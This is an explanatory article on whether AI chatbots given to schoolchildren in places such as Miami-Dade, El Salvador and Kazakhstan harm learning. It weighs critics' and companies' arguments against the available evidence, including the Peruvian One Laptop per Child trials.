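# Do Classroom AI Chatbots Harm Children's Learning? The Evidence and the Warnings

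## What schools were offered, and how harm to learning is measured

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. In 2025 and 2026, technology companies and governments brought chatbots into schools in many countries, sometimes for students and sometimes only for teachers. Supporters expect them to save teachers time and to give each student something close to a personal tutor. Critics call the rollout an experiment on children that could weaken their learning and critical thinking and expose their data. Much of the argument about learning concerns what students can still do when they no longer have the chatbot.

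### General-purpose chatbots, tutoring chatbots and school editions

ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Copilot (Microsoft), Claude (Anthropic) and Grok (xAI, Elon Musk's AI company) are general-purpose chatbots. A student can ask any of them to explain photosynthesis or to write an entire essay on the causes of the First World War. Unless someone has restricted the chatbot, it will write the essay in seconds.

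A tutoring chatbot often runs on the same underlying model as a general-purpose chatbot, but with instructions to give hints, ask what the student has tried, and hold back the answer. Those instructions and limits are its guardrails. For example, Estonia's school version of ChatGPT replies to students with questions (Singer, 2026, *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns*).

A chatbot's "school edition" is usually a version of the consumer product rather than a tutoring chatbot, and the main differences are who controls the account and how the company handles the data. ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's edition for schools and universities, offers the company's latest models with stronger security, privacy protections and controls for administrators, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Moves Early on AI in Education Through OpenAI Partnership*. It also lets an institution build its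 own customized versions. None of these features stops the program from writing a student's essay, though a school could build a version that refuses to.

### Who got what

Many of the very large numbers in the announcements of 2025 and 2026 are for people who would receive training or teachers who would receive software, and the number of children with a chatbot to use is smaller.

Miami-Dade County in Florida, the third-largest school district in the United States, did give students a chatbot, Google's Gemini. By August 2025 every high school student and teacher in the district had access, according to *Miami-Dade County Public Schools uses Gemini for Education*, written for Google (Valle, 2025). In one lesson that spring, a teacher had 11th graders who had already read about John F. Kennedy tell Gemini to act like him and explain his "new frontier" policies, then analyze the result (WLRN,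 *How Miami schools are leading 100,000 students into the AI future*, 2025). The district has since expanded the program, announcing in February 2026 that Gemini would include free full-length practice exams for the SAT, a college admissions test (Miami-Dade County Public Schools, 2026). Neighboring Broward County instead gave Copilot to thousands of teachers and staff.

The biggest promise was made in El Salvador, where xAI (2025) announced on December 11, 2025, that it would deploy Grok across more than 5,000 public schools within two years, as a tutor for over one million students. By September 2026 the country's AI tutoring program had reached more than 1,000 schools, and President Nayib Bukele was promising the rest within 18 months, according to Minero (2026), in *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*. Giving Grok to a million students is therefore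 still a plan, and Grok is only part of what Salvadoran children use today. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) lists two other developers, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, along with teacher training, new materials and better internet connections.

In November 2025, Kazakhstan's government signed a deal with OpenAI and the financial company Freedom Holding for 165,000 free ChatGPT Edu licenses: 100,000 for staff in preschools, secondary schools and vocational colleges, 62,800 for administrators and university faculty, and 2,200 for members of a technology hub. None are for schoolchildren. The state is separately trying to bring AI to pupils, but in August 2026 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev complained that officials had not properly carried out his May decree on AI in schools, according to The Times of Central Asia's *AI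 in Education*. The same article describes a pilot in ten small rural schools, due to begin in September, with personalized fourth-grade mathematics among its subjects. Officials planned to extend it to 50 schools in November and to another 300 in January 2027.

In the United Arab Emirates, the headline number was more than 200,000 students and educators, but most of that figure refers to training. Microsoft (2025) described equipping over 250,000 students, staff and faculty with AI skills. The only number it gave for Copilot access was "almost 10,000 teachers and students in private schools," about 4 percent of the 250,000.

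Thailand's program consists of lessons about AI. Microsoft (2025) and two Thai ministries launched it in June 2025 with online courses aimed at more than 600,000 high school students. Chatbots were only a future plan, intended to help educators adapt lesson plans. Microsoft later reported that 160,507 educators had completed AI training between October 2025 and March 2026.

The funding for American teachers was similar. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic put more than $23 million into one of the country's largest teachers' unions to train its members on their products, according to Landymore in *Tech Giants Pushing AI Into Schools Is a Huge, Ethically Bankrupt Experiment*. The deal did not provide chatbots to students.

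Perhaps the widest-reaching change came in August 2026 and required no deal. Google opened Gemini to schoolchildren of every age inside Google Classroom, which it says serves more than 150 million students and teachers. Until then, Gemini was switched on there only for students 18 and older. Jiang (2026), in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*, notes that the new tab appears only where a district had already allowed students to use Gemini's app or notebook tool, and that administrators can turn it off. Students can use it to make flashcards and practice quizzes from their course materials and to get help with math and writing assignments. Google's competitors were more restrictive as of September. Microsoft's Copilot is off by default for school students, and a district can enable it only for those 13 and older. Anthropic bars minors from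 Claude, while OpenAI excludes students from its free workspace for teachers and offers its teen version of ChatGPT through personal accounts.

A teacher may use ChatGPT well or badly to draft a quiz, but the students still have to answer it themselves. The worry about lost learning therefore applies much more directly to Miami-Dade or El Salvador than to Kazakhstan's 165,000 licenses.

### With the chatbot and without it

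Researchers can measure assisted performance, which is how well a student does while the chatbot is available, or they can give an unaided test, without the chatbot, to measure what the student has learned. Results can improve on one measure and worsen on the other.

Suppose two classes of 30 students, equally good at mathematics, spend three weeks on fractions. Class A practices with a general-purpose chatbot and class B with a textbook. On the practice problems, class A gets 90 percent right and class B gets 70 percent. Then the teacher collects the laptops and gives everyone the same test. Class A averages 60 out of 100, and class B averages 68.

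A company selling the chatbot could truthfully report that it raised practice scores by 20 percentage points, while a critic could truthfully report that it lowered test scores by 8 points. If class A had scored 75 on the test, the chatbot would have raised both scores. Readers can't tell from the practice scores alone whether the chatbot raised or lowered test scores.

How well people perform without AI matters more at school than it often does at work. An employer who wants a good report may not mind how much of it a machine wrote, but schoolwork usually has no value in itself. Students write essays on *Macbeth* for what they learn by writing them. They also need some skill without the tool to check its work, since a student who cannot do fractions will have trouble noticing when a chatbot gets one wrong.

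### Why handing over the work might cost something

Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for handing mental work to a tool, such as memory to a shopping list or arithmetic to a calculator. It is usually sensible because it frees attention for something else, as when a physics student uses a calculator and can concentrate on the physics. But it defeats the purpose of an exercise when the tool does the work the student is meant to practice, as when a seven-year-old uses a calculator for a page of multiplication. Homework outsourcing, where a chatbot does a student's homework, is the extreme case.

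The reason to expect harm comes from memory research much older than chatbots. Recalling a fact or method makes it easier to recall later, and does so more reliably than rereading it. In the classic experiment, students who reread a passage tend to do better on a test a few minutes later than students who try to recall it, but worse after a week. Rereading also feels more productive at the time, so students are poor judges of which method is working. A clear, fluent answer from a chatbot could create the same false confidence.

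Effort doesn't always lead to learning, though. A beginner who has no idea how to start a problem can stare at it for half an hour and learn nothing, and would do better to study a worked solution. Difficulty is useful when the student can mostly overcome it. A chatbot might remove that useful difficulty, or it might bring an impossible problem within reach, and the theory alone can't show which effect is larger in a real classroom.

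### How big is a difference?

Tests use different scales, so researchers convert results into standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average. When scores follow the usual bell shape, about two thirds of them fall within one SD of the average.

Suppose the SD on the invented fractions test is 16 points. Class A finished 8 points behind class B, which is half an SD, so the middle student in class A would have beaten only about 31 percent of class B. On a reading test with an SD of 80 points, a 40-point gap would be the same size. Half an SD is a large difference in education research, where a school program that raises scores by 0.2 SD in a large study has done very well.

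Measuring a difference in SDs shows how large it is, but not how sure we can be of it. With 30 students in each class, chance alone would produce a gap of half an SD or more, in either direction, slightly more than one time in twenty. If class A also had the weaker teacher, the comparison is even less reliable.

### Why surveys and comparisons are not enough

In Thailand, Microsoft surveyed 1,414 school administrators and participating educators after the training program, and 99.7 percent reported that AI significantly helps reduce learning gaps. That figure is based on the opinions of adults who took part in the program, not on student test scores.

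Correlations are better, but they can't establish cause on their own. If a study finds that heavy chatbot users get lower grades, the chatbot may be hurting them, or students who were already struggling may turn to it more often. Adjusting for earlier grades or family income helps, as does following the same students over time, but researchers can adjust only for what they have measured.

In June 2026, 1,198 students in 171 pilot schools in El Salvador, about seven per school, took PISA for Schools. This is a school-level version of PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds in science, reading and mathematics run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Bukele announced that the students' results were comparable with the 2022 averages of Germany and Sweden. The country as a whole did far worse on PISA 2025, averaging between 346 and 385 in the three subjects, according to El Salvador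 in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026). PISA's designers originally set one SD at about 100 points, so the German and Swedish averages are roughly one SD or more above El Salvador's.

If AI tutors had done that in little more than a year, the program would be among the most effective in the history of schooling. The way the schools were selected offers another explanation for at least part of the gap. Officials chose 171 schools with suitable buildings, internet connections and communities willing to adopt the new model, as Bukele explained in Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026). He conceded that this selection affects the results, but argued that the government can create the same conditions elsewhere. The government can install internet connections, but it may find it harder to persuade communities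 to adopt the model.

A second problem is that the pilot changed many things at once, which would matter even if pilot schools and other schools matched perfectly. Teachers got training, schools got equipment, and El Salvador in English (2026) reports that teacher attendance rose. Children may learn more just because their teacher is in the room. Bukele has warned against crediting the AI tutors alone.

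A randomized trial deals with both problems by letting chance decide who gets the chatbot. El Salvador could have taken 340 schools that were ready for the program, given all of them the training and the connections, and drawn lots to decide which half received the AI tutor in the first year. Any other differences between the two halves would then be due to chance, including differences in things nobody measured, such as how ambitious the parents are. If the schools with tutors did better on an unaided test by more than chance could plausibly explain, researchers could attribute the improvement to the tutor.

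Trials also have limits. Each one tests a particular chatbot on particular students for a set time, and a three-week result may not hold for a school year. Even a carefully randomized trial does not show how a chatbot affects learning if it measures only how students perform while using it.

A newer difficulty is that comparison groups without chatbots are also hard to find. When Jiang spoke to Michael Martin, the principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, Gemini was switched off at the school, but nearly all of his students could already reach it on their smartphones. A trial in a school like that would compare students who have the school's chatbot plus their own with students who have only their own. It could show the effect of the school providing a chatbot, but not how the same teenagers would have learned without any chatbot.

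## The critics' case against chatbots in class

In a New York Times report published on January 2, 2026, Singer covers many of the complaints about the rollout. She cites warnings from children's and health groups, a study from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University suggesting that chatbots may weaken critical thinking, problems with cheating and chatbots' confident errors, and the poor results of an earlier program to give laptops to children in developing countries. She also includes the companies' side, such as their promise to prepare children for an economy full of AI. Singer notes that teachers have few rigorous studies to guide them. Even Drew Bent, who leads education work at Anthropic, told her that people in the field still need to figure out "what's working and what's not working."

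Frank Landymore's later article for the technology site Futurism gave much the same facts about schools in a far angrier tone. The headline called the push an "ethically bankrupt experiment on innocent children" that would likely end in disaster. Singer had written that chatbots "may diminish" critical thinking, but Landymore wrote that the Microsoft study found they atrophy it. That study surveyed working adults, so we can't learn much about ten-year-olds from either version.

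Landymore's claims about learning rest only on that study and the laptops. The article's most alarming passages are about users, many of them teenagers and young adults, whose long exchanges with chatbots have drawn them into delusions, and in some cases ended in suicide or murder. Landymore adds that, according to OpenAI's own data, perhaps half a million ChatGPT users had conversations showing signs of psychosis. These are claims about safety rather than learning. A chatbot could be dangerous for a lonely 15-year-old and still teach algebra well, or be safe and teach nothing. A school that hands one out needs evidence on both questions, because evidence on one doesn't settle the other.

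### Consent and the burden of proof

Critics were calling school AI an experiment well before 2026. In *Time for a Pause*, a brief for the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado Boulder, Williamson, Molnar and Boninger (2024) warned that unregulated AI would turn students and teachers into "involuntary test subjects." The argument from consent is that giving people a product with unknown effects is experimenting on them, which requires their informed agreement, or their parents' if they are children. Schoolchildren have to attend school and do the work their teachers set, so using a chatbot in class doesn't count as agreeing to it. On this argument, schools should not make them use one.

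The premise about agreement is doubtful. Schools change textbooks, timetables and ways of teaching reading all the time, sometimes on thin evidence, and they rarely ask parents for permission. If the argument rules out chatbots, it seems to rule out a new phonics scheme as well. Critics can answer that a chatbot, unlike a textbook, collects data, produces text that no teacher has checked, and can do the exercises itself. But then the argument depends on how harmful those differences are, not only on consent. The argument also has little force against a chatbot that a teenager chooses to use at home.

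Oddly, though, a university researcher who wanted to try a chatbot on 200 students would first have to take the plan to an ethics board, while a school district can give the same chatbot to 100,000 students without doing so.

In the same brief, Williamson and colleagues make the better argument that anyone bringing AI into schools should first show that it improves on what schools already do. Part of their reason is that mistakes would be hard to undo, because once AI is part of a school's daily routines, the school could remove it only by dismantling those routines. If nobody has yet shown that improvement, it follows that schools should wait. Williamson and colleagues ask districts to hold off until the public has seen compelling evidence, or at least a clear explanation, that the AI product beats methods that need no digital technology. That comparison is demanding, because a chatbot might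 do better than leaving a struggling student alone with a worksheet and still do worse than a smaller class, which they also recommend.

The critics' premise that good evidence is missing has held up fairly well since 2024. Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and the science of learning, cites a Stanford review that found credible causal evidence in only 20 of more than 800 studies of AI in schools. In *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, Riley (2026) also points to a widely read analysis, since retracted by its publisher, that claimed large learning gains. But a shortage of good studies doesn't show that chatbots harm learning, though critics sometimes treat it as if it does.

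Waiting also does more harm in some places than in others. In *How AI can transform Africa's learning crisis into a development opportunity*, Steven Vosloo (2025), a digital policy specialist at UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, reports that 89 percent of children in sub-Saharan Africa cannot read a simple text by age 10. Vosloo is not enthusiastic about handing out software, but a rule of waiting for evidence that sounds prudent in Miami could hurt children in a village without a qualified mathematics teacher. The burden-of-proof argument works well against giving a chatbot to a whole country at once, but not against a trial, because some schools have to try a chatbot before anyone can have evidence about it.

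### Young customers

Critics also distrust the companies selling the chatbots. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic are competing to supply the chatbot that teachers and students use, and the winner could shape how a generation studies for years, according to Axios' *AI giants fight to win the classroom* (2026). Singer later investigated the industry's influence and found that it extends from the $23 million teachers' union deal to industry-written Advanced Placement courses, which are college-level classes taught in high schools, and a decade of Chromebooks, the cheap laptops that run Google's software, according to a summary in The Next Web's *How Google, Microsoft and OpenAI came to shape what US children learn*.

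Critics argue that a company profits when children get into the habit of using its product, but the qualities that form the habit, such as quick and complete answers, don't always help children learn. The company therefore has a reason to promote its chatbot in schools whether or not students learn from it, so in the critics' view, schools shouldn't take its word that they do.

History gives some support to that suspicion. The Star's *AI literacy is trending in schools. Here's why* (2026) recounts that the industry has promised schools better learning and better careers since the first personal computers of the late 1970s. Campaigns for computer, internet, mobile and even virtual reality literacy came and went, and some of the promises failed.

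A profit motive doesn't make a product bad. Textbook publishers want customers too, and a company hoping to keep a 14-year-old as a customer for the next 50 years might decide that teaching her well is good business. The argument is a much better reason to want independent evidence about school chatbots than to predict what that evidence will show.

### When the tool does the thinking

The remaining argument is that students learn less when a chatbot does their work. In *AI in the Classroom Is Often Harmful* (2025), Alfie Kohn, a longtime critic of grades and standardized testing, borrows a novelist's comparison: students who have a chatbot write for them are like people who bring a forklift to the gym, which lifts the weights without making anyone stronger. He means this to apply to reading too, since a student who reads only the summary misses what she would have noticed while reading the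 book.

The critics' premises are that students learn by doing the mental work an assignment demands, that a chatbot can do that work for them, and that many students will let it. If all three hold, many students will learn less. The first two are hard to dispute for a general-purpose chatbot. The third depends on the student, the teacher and the chatbot's setup, and Kohn thinks ordinary schooling makes it worse. Students who see school as a series of graded tasks on the way to a diploma have a strong incentive to finish them with as little effort as possible. Kohn describes a loop in which a teacher generates the lesson plan with AI, the students generate the answers, and the teacher's software grades them.

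Daniel Willingham, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, proposes in *Students should only use AI for things* that students working on their own should use AI only for things "they already know how to do well." He argues that the point of schoolwork is the thinking, so a machine should take over only the parts that no longer teach the student much. A college engineering student can use a calculator for long multiplication, but a student who is still learning algebra should not use a calculator's algebra functions.

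Several large American districts allow students to brainstorm with a chatbot or have it edit their drafts, provided the student stays in charge and says what the chatbot contributed. Willingham thinks this is a mistake because students learn from brainstorming and editing, and so should do both themselves. He thinks the loss of the take-home paper is especially serious. Teachers could warn students that they wouldn't have a calculator in the exam, but he knows of no classroom test that demands the same thinking as a ten-page paper.

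Willingham takes up two objections. One is that a chatbot could support beginners by suggesting improvements to their clumsy first attempts. He replies that beginners don't know enough to ask good questions, so they will type something vague and accept whatever polished version comes back. Some students will instead ask for criticism or counterarguments, but he thinks human nature makes it unrealistic to count on this. The other objection is that people still need practice after they become competent. A ninth grader who can write a decent paragraph shouldn't stop writing paragraphs. This is why he added the word "well," and he leaves it to teachers to judge when a student no longer needs to practice a task.

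That judgment would be difficult in a class of 30, where the same task may be routine for one student and new to another. Following the rule would also leave younger children with almost nothing to use a chatbot for. But Willingham limits it to independent use of general-purpose chatbots. He excludes teachers' own use and products built to give instruction, which he calls "a different matter." So his argument counts against using an unrestricted Gemini for homework, but leaves open whether a good tutoring chatbot would help.

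Riley is less willing to leave that open. He describes teenagers as "willingly automating cognition" and thinks that is what the technology is for. Students don't need coaxing to use chatbots, as they often did with earlier school software. In 2024 the education writer Laurence Holt argued that the benefits reported for such software often applied only to the 5 percent of students who used it as intended. Riley's main evidence that chatbot use does harm is a study of about 27,000 Chinese secondary students whose exam results suffered after they took up AI. He also takes Willingham's rule further, arguing that a tool students should use only for what they can already do isn't a learning tool at all. That argument holds for a chatbot that simply hands over answers, but not for the products that Willingham exempted.

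### The Brookings premortem

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published the broadest version of the critics' case in January 2026. In *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, Burns, Winthrop and colleagues ran what they call a premortem, asking in advance what could go wrong for people under 18 and how to prevent it.

Between January and September 2025, the researchers interviewed 226 people (117 teachers, 68 students and 41 parents), held focus groups with 71 experts and consulted others. This made a total of 505 participations across 50 countries. They also reviewed more than 400 articles and studies. Another part of the research used Delphi panels of 21 education leaders and AI specialists. In such panels, experts typically answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing what the others said.

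The researchers concluded that the risks currently overshadow the benefits. They reasoned that the risks differ in kind from the benefits, and did not add up the two on a common scale. If AI damages a child's ability to learn, or her relationships with teachers and classmates, they argued, she loses what she would need to benefit from it. They listed risks to cognitive development, social and emotional development, trust, safety, independence and equality. One student said of AI's appeal, "It's easy. You don't need to (use) your brain." A teacher quoted by Fortune (2026) said of today's students, "They can't think. They can't solve problems."

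The critics acknowledge that AI has substantial benefits. Burns and colleagues credit it with widening access to education, saving teachers time, improving some learning outcomes, personalizing lessons, helping students with disabilities and improving assessment. GBH, the Boston public broadcaster, reported some of the details. One program for Afghan girls, whom the Taliban bar from school after the primary years, used AI to digitize the national curriculum and sends lessons over WhatsApp in Dari, Pashto and English. In an American study, teachers who used AI saved nearly six hours a week. Teachers also found it useful for adjusting the difficulty of reading passages, especially for students learning a second language.

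A premortem is a good way to find possible harms, but because it asks people to look for trouble, it can't show how common or how large those harms are. Interviews with worried teachers also don't measure how well students do on tests without a chatbot's help. William Penuel, an education professor, reviewed the Brookings report for the National Education Policy Center. According to the center's *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026), he praised the report's range of views and research but found that it did not systematically weigh evidence by quality or type. The researchers say they wanted to start a conversation, not to have the last word.

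The verdict also covers much more than chatbots in class. The Brookings Institution's *AI's future for students is in our hands*, a commentary on the findings, includes among the threats unsupervised use outside school and AI companions that exploit children's loneliness. It also blames business models built on student data and engagement. A parent could accept all of that and still favor a supervised chatbot in a mathematics lesson. Burns and colleagues allow for this view. They associate the benefits with "narrow" uses of AI and the risks with "wide" ones, and they recommend tools that "teach, not tell."

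### What happened with One Laptop per Child

Singer and Landymore both compare school chatbots with One Laptop per Child, a program that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Media Lab in 2005. It aimed to give children in poor countries a tough, simple computer, the XO. The planned price was $100, but governments paid about $200. Peru bought 902,000 of the computers, more than any other country, when it was spending roughly $438 a year on each primary school student.

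Peru is also where researchers tested the idea properly. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) compared 209 rural primary schools that won laptops in a random draw with 110 that did not. About 15 months in, 82 percent of students in the laptop schools had used a computer at school in the past week, against 26 percent in the others. The two groups' average scores in mathematics and language differed by only 0.003 standard deviations (SD), although the trial was too imprecise to rule out an effect of about 0.1 SD in either direction. Students with laptops did slightly better on tests of general cognitive skills, but the researchers called that result inconclusive in the final version, published in 2017.

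*Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer, more precise trial with results that were no more encouraging. The researchers used records through 2019 from 531 other rural schools, again chosen by lottery. They could rule out average gains larger than 0.05 SD in second-grade mathematics and 0.03 SD in reading. The share of students moving up to the next grade each year was about 1 percentage point lower in the laptop schools. A survey four years into the program found no improvement in cognitive skills. Students had become much better at operating the XO, by 0.40 SD, but no better at using the internet. Their teachers were supposed to get 40 hours of training, but the teachers' digital skills did not improve, and they made little use of the laptops in class.

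Singer was therefore right that the laptops improved neither cognitive skills nor schoolwork. Parts of the laptop program also seem similar to the adoption of classroom chatbots. Governments bought the laptops before finding out whether they worked, and a week of training did little to change how teachers taught. The narrow gain in computer skills is a warning for AI literacy programs, since practice with one company's chatbot may mainly teach students to use that chatbot.

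The comparison is a weak guide to what chatbots will do, though. The XO laptops in these schools had almost no internet access and no software tied directly to the mathematics or language curriculum. Computer logs from the first trial showed that much of the use went to games, music, recording and word processing. The laptops didn't change how long children spent on homework. They failed because they had so little to do with schoolwork, whereas critics fear chatbots because they can do all of it. Landymore, who makes the comparison, also writes that no earlier tool has so thoroughly outsourced thinking. If that is true, we can't learn much about chatbots from a trial of laptops that outsourced none of it. The Peruvian results show that a government can spend a lot of money on school technology and get nothing for it, which is a different worry from falling scores.

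Cueto and colleagues also cite more encouraging research on Peruvian schools that got internet access, where second graders' results rose by 0.02 to 0.03 SD after a year and by 0.06 to 0.11 SD after five. That study was not a randomized trial, so it deserves less confidence, but it suggests that schools may need years to learn how to use a technology. In a later summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026) note that technology has raised results in developing countries mostly when it came with structure, such as guided after-school lessons. These researchers, who ran the laptop trials, don't treat them as a case against AI and want research into whether it could make teaching more personal.

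Vosloo, whose warning both journalists quoted, wrote that One Laptop per Child had led to wasted money and poor learning, and that unguided AI might "actively deskill students and teachers." He means that people lose abilities, or never develop them, because they hand the work to a machine. A teacher who lets AI write every lesson plan could be deskilled as much as her students. His warning was specifically about unguided use. He was drawing on an experiment with 150 people, from secondary students to professionals, in which free use of AI encouraged cognitive offloading, while prompts that made people pause and test their assumptions reduced it. He wrote that with that kind of support, good teachers, and systems designed for local languages and curricula, "the potential is enormous." He objects to governments handing out the technology before these are in place.

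### How far the critics would go

The critics disagree about what schools should do now. Iceland has chosen one of the more cautious options. Several hundred teachers there are trying Gemini or Claude for tasks such as lesson planning, and researchers at the University of Iceland will study how they use them. Singer reports that students are not included for now, partly because officials worry that relying on chatbots could weaken teaching and learning. One of the teachers, Tinna Arnardottir, told her that students were already "trusting A.I. blindly" outside school and needed help learning to work with it. Williamson and colleagues wanted a complete pause on new AI products in schools, and then a government body in each American state to approve or reject them.

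In *What Will It Take to Get A.I. Out of Schools?*, published in The New Yorker, Jessica Winter reports that a growing number of parents, educators and cognitive scientists reject the technology industry's assumption that AI-aided education is necessary and inevitable. Winter is one of those parents, and has told her own children for years that chatbots are manipulative and dangerous. Kohn also objects to calling AI inevitable. He suggests that skeptics find one another and speak up, and he imagines schools with signs on the wall certifying them as AI-free.

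Keeping AI out of schools would not stop children from using it elsewhere. Burns and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 91 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used generative AI in their personal lives. A member of their steering committee said, "Our students are not regularly accessing AI, but our kids are." Parents who want chatbots out of class can reasonably reply that AI use outside school makes the classroom more important, because it may be the only place where an adult can make sure children do the work themselves.

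## The case for chatbots in class, and for guided use

Many schools don't have enough teachers to give each child much individual attention, and the companies selling chatbots begin their case with that shortage. *AI and learning* (Gomes and Ibrahim, 2025), written for Google, cites a projection that the world will need 44 million more teachers by 2030. A teacher with 40 students can't go back over fractions with the five who are lost while finding harder problems for the three who are bored. A chatbot could help all eight at once, and again in the evening, when some of them have nobody else to ask.

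### What the companies and ministries promise

OpenAI (2026) said at launch that Education for Countries, its program for governments, would "personalize learning, reduce administrative burden, and prepare students for the workforce." Governments make similar claims. According to Astana Hub, the country's technology park, Kazakhstan's position is that AI "does not replace teachers, but enhances their professional capabilities." In El Salvador, xAI promised both rural and urban children tutoring that "adjusts to each student's pace, preferences, and mastery level." President Bukele meant it as praise when he called his country "a testbed for innovation," but the phrase is close to what critics mean by an experiment.

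The argument that chatbots can give every student a tutor is most persuasive where students would otherwise have none. In a well-staffed school, a chatbot has to do better than the available teachers, which is harder.

The argument that students need AI skills for future jobs is also weaker for younger children. OpenAI cites projections that nearly 40 percent of the core skills workers use will change by 2030, and in a Microsoft survey (2026), 87 percent of educators and 79 percent of students agreed that knowing how to use AI well matters for students' futures. That is a good reason to teach a 17-year-old something about AI, but a seven-year-old won't look for a full-time job until the late 2030s. If skills change as fast as OpenAI expects, practice with today's chatbots will be out of date by then.

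OpenAI also openly wants people to use AI more. It describes a "capability overhang," a gap between what AI tools can do and how people use them, and calls education systems a critical route to closing it. Closing the gap would bring OpenAI more customers. A president who has promised AI tutors to a million children also has reasons to want good news about them, even though ministries don't sell chatbots.

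### What Microsoft's researchers concede

Some of the clearest warnings come from Microsoft, one of these companies. In *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*, a review of recent studies, Kathleen Walker and Mihaela Vorvoreanu find that students using AI often overestimate what they have learned.

In experiments with students learning to program in Python, AI did the most damage to those who knew least at the start, and students who had used it thought they were better than their graded work showed. Walker and Vorvoreanu also worry about reliance. In a reading experiment, 344 high school students sent a chatbot more than 4,000 prompts but questioned whether it was right in only six.

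Their first advice to teachers is "Don't introduce GenAI too early," meaning before students have mastered the basics of a subject. This is close to Willingham's rule that students should use AI only for what they already do well. They also recommend limiting copy and paste, and giving regular quizzes so that students find out what they don't know.

The review describes an assistant at the University of California, Berkeley, that gave programming students hints but not solutions. It let some of them finish their homework up to 50 percent faster than the previous year's class, with no appreciable fall in grades. Questions on the course's online forum, which human teaching assistants answer, fell by 75 percent. Students presumably got help sooner, but they also had less contact with the people teaching them. As Walker and Vorvoreanu note, there are few studies of schoolchildren and no long-term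 data, so both their warnings and the companies' promises rest largely on studies of university students.

Microsoft's testimony to Congress was more upbeat. In *Building an AI-Ready America*, Knox (2026), the company's director of education policy, said that teachers using its Reading Progress tool "report increased comprehension" among students. This is teachers' opinion, which is weaker evidence than the kind sought in the review. But Knox also asked Congress to support research on how AI affects student outcomes.

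Other companies admit the same gap in the evidence that Drew Bent of Anthropic acknowledged to Singer. In Google's white paper *AI and the Future of Learning*, Gomes, Phillips and colleagues (2025) acknowledge "urgent challenges and unknowns." In May, OpenAI (2026) said it wanted research partnerships with governments to "create the evidence base for safe and effective use." In the same update, it reported that 44,000 active educators in Kazakhstan had sent ChatGPT Edu 1.5 million prompts in a month, or about 34 each. These figures show that teachers are using it, but they don't measure whether students are learning more. A study with the University of Tartu and Stanford, covering more than 20,000 Estonian students, should be more informative, and OpenAI has promised to publish the findings.

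### The benefits that critics accept

Most critics accept that chatbots help teachers prepare lessons. In Iceland's pilot, one teacher used Claude to make a game in which students work out whether they are better suited to sales, marketing or management. Another uploaded vocabulary lists and got back matching games and speed challenges, which she checked for errors before her class saw them.

The time savings could be large. The American study put them at nearly six hours a week, and Slovak university educators told OpenAI that they saved around five. Slides by Google's Matias give an average of 10 hours for teachers in a six-month pilot in Northern Ireland. The Slovak and Northern Irish figures are the users' own estimates, and people who volunteer for a pilot may be keener than their colleagues. The figures also don't show whether teachers spend some of the saved hours on students or whether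 AI-drafted lessons are no worse than the old ones, and students gain only if both are true.

The evidence on language is less direct. GBH reported that teachers use AI to translate materials and write to parents, but that shows only that they find it useful. Walker and Vorvoreanu describe an analysis of 1.1 million pieces of writing from American college course forums, in which the gap between linguistically advantaged and disadvantaged students narrowed after chatbots arrived, especially for non-native English speakers. Richer students benefited more. Students could also use a chatbot to write the posts, so the gap may have narrowed without their English improving.

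For students with disabilities, how well they do with the tool may be what matters. A screen reader is useful to a blind student even if he can't read the same text without it. University students with disabilities have told researchers that AI made course materials more accessible and helped them find resources without asking someone else, according to the Microsoft review. Those are adults describing their own experience. The case is less simple for a nine-year-old with dyslexia, who may need a tool to read his science textbook to him but still needs to learn to read.

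### Is a chatbot like a calculator?

A common reply to fears about lost skills is that people once worried about calculators too. Walker and Vorvoreanu write that people distrusted the calculator and the printing press at first and then adapted to them, but they add that generative AI "may be different."

Suppose a train leaves at 9:40 and travels 210 kilometers at 90 kilometers an hour, and a student has to work out when it arrives. A calculator will divide 210 by 90, but the student still has to know that division is the right step, convert 2.33 hours to two hours and 20 minutes, and add that to 9:40 to get noon. A chatbot can do all of this from a photograph of the page and write out the working.

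A chatbot's written working can also give the student false confidence, which a calculator showing only 2.33 is unlikely to do. Chatbots sometimes get a division wrong, while calculators practically never do. Better chatbots will make fewer errors, but they will make it more tempting to hand over the whole problem.

The calculator analogy holds in one respect. Schools generally taught arithmetic by hand before they allowed calculators, and many kept some tests calculator-free. If chatbots are like calculators, schools should introduce them late and test students without them. This supports guided use, but not making Gemini available to children of every age.

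### Teaching students to use what they already have

Andreas Schleicher, who runs PISA at the OECD, is the best-known advocate of guided use. The argument for it is that students will use chatbots anyway, so it is better that they learn how from a teacher. In *Designing safe AI systems for education*, Schleicher writes that generative AI "came in through the wi-fi," without schools inviting it. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, 46 percent of students in its member countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. A poll in Estonia found that more than 90 percent of high schoolers were already using them for schoolwork, which was part of the reason for the national program there.

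Schleicher wants AI to be "a scaffold, not a crutch," which suggests that a good tool would give students less help as they improve. He sets conditions that the companies' announcements tend to leave out. Students need enough knowledge to judge what a chatbot tells them, and on whether young children should use general-purpose chatbots for homework, he says, "Probably not." He is more favorable to products built for teaching, even in primary school. He compares AI with scissors, which are blunt in the early grades, and with chemistry labs, which schools keep locked until students have been trained.

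He also acknowledges evidence against chatbots in the OECD's *Foreword* to the latest PISA results, where he reports that students who use them for tasks such as summarizing texts score lower in science, on average, than those who don't. In response, he wants to protect time for reading, because he thinks students need to be able to concentrate and interpret a text before they can use AI well.

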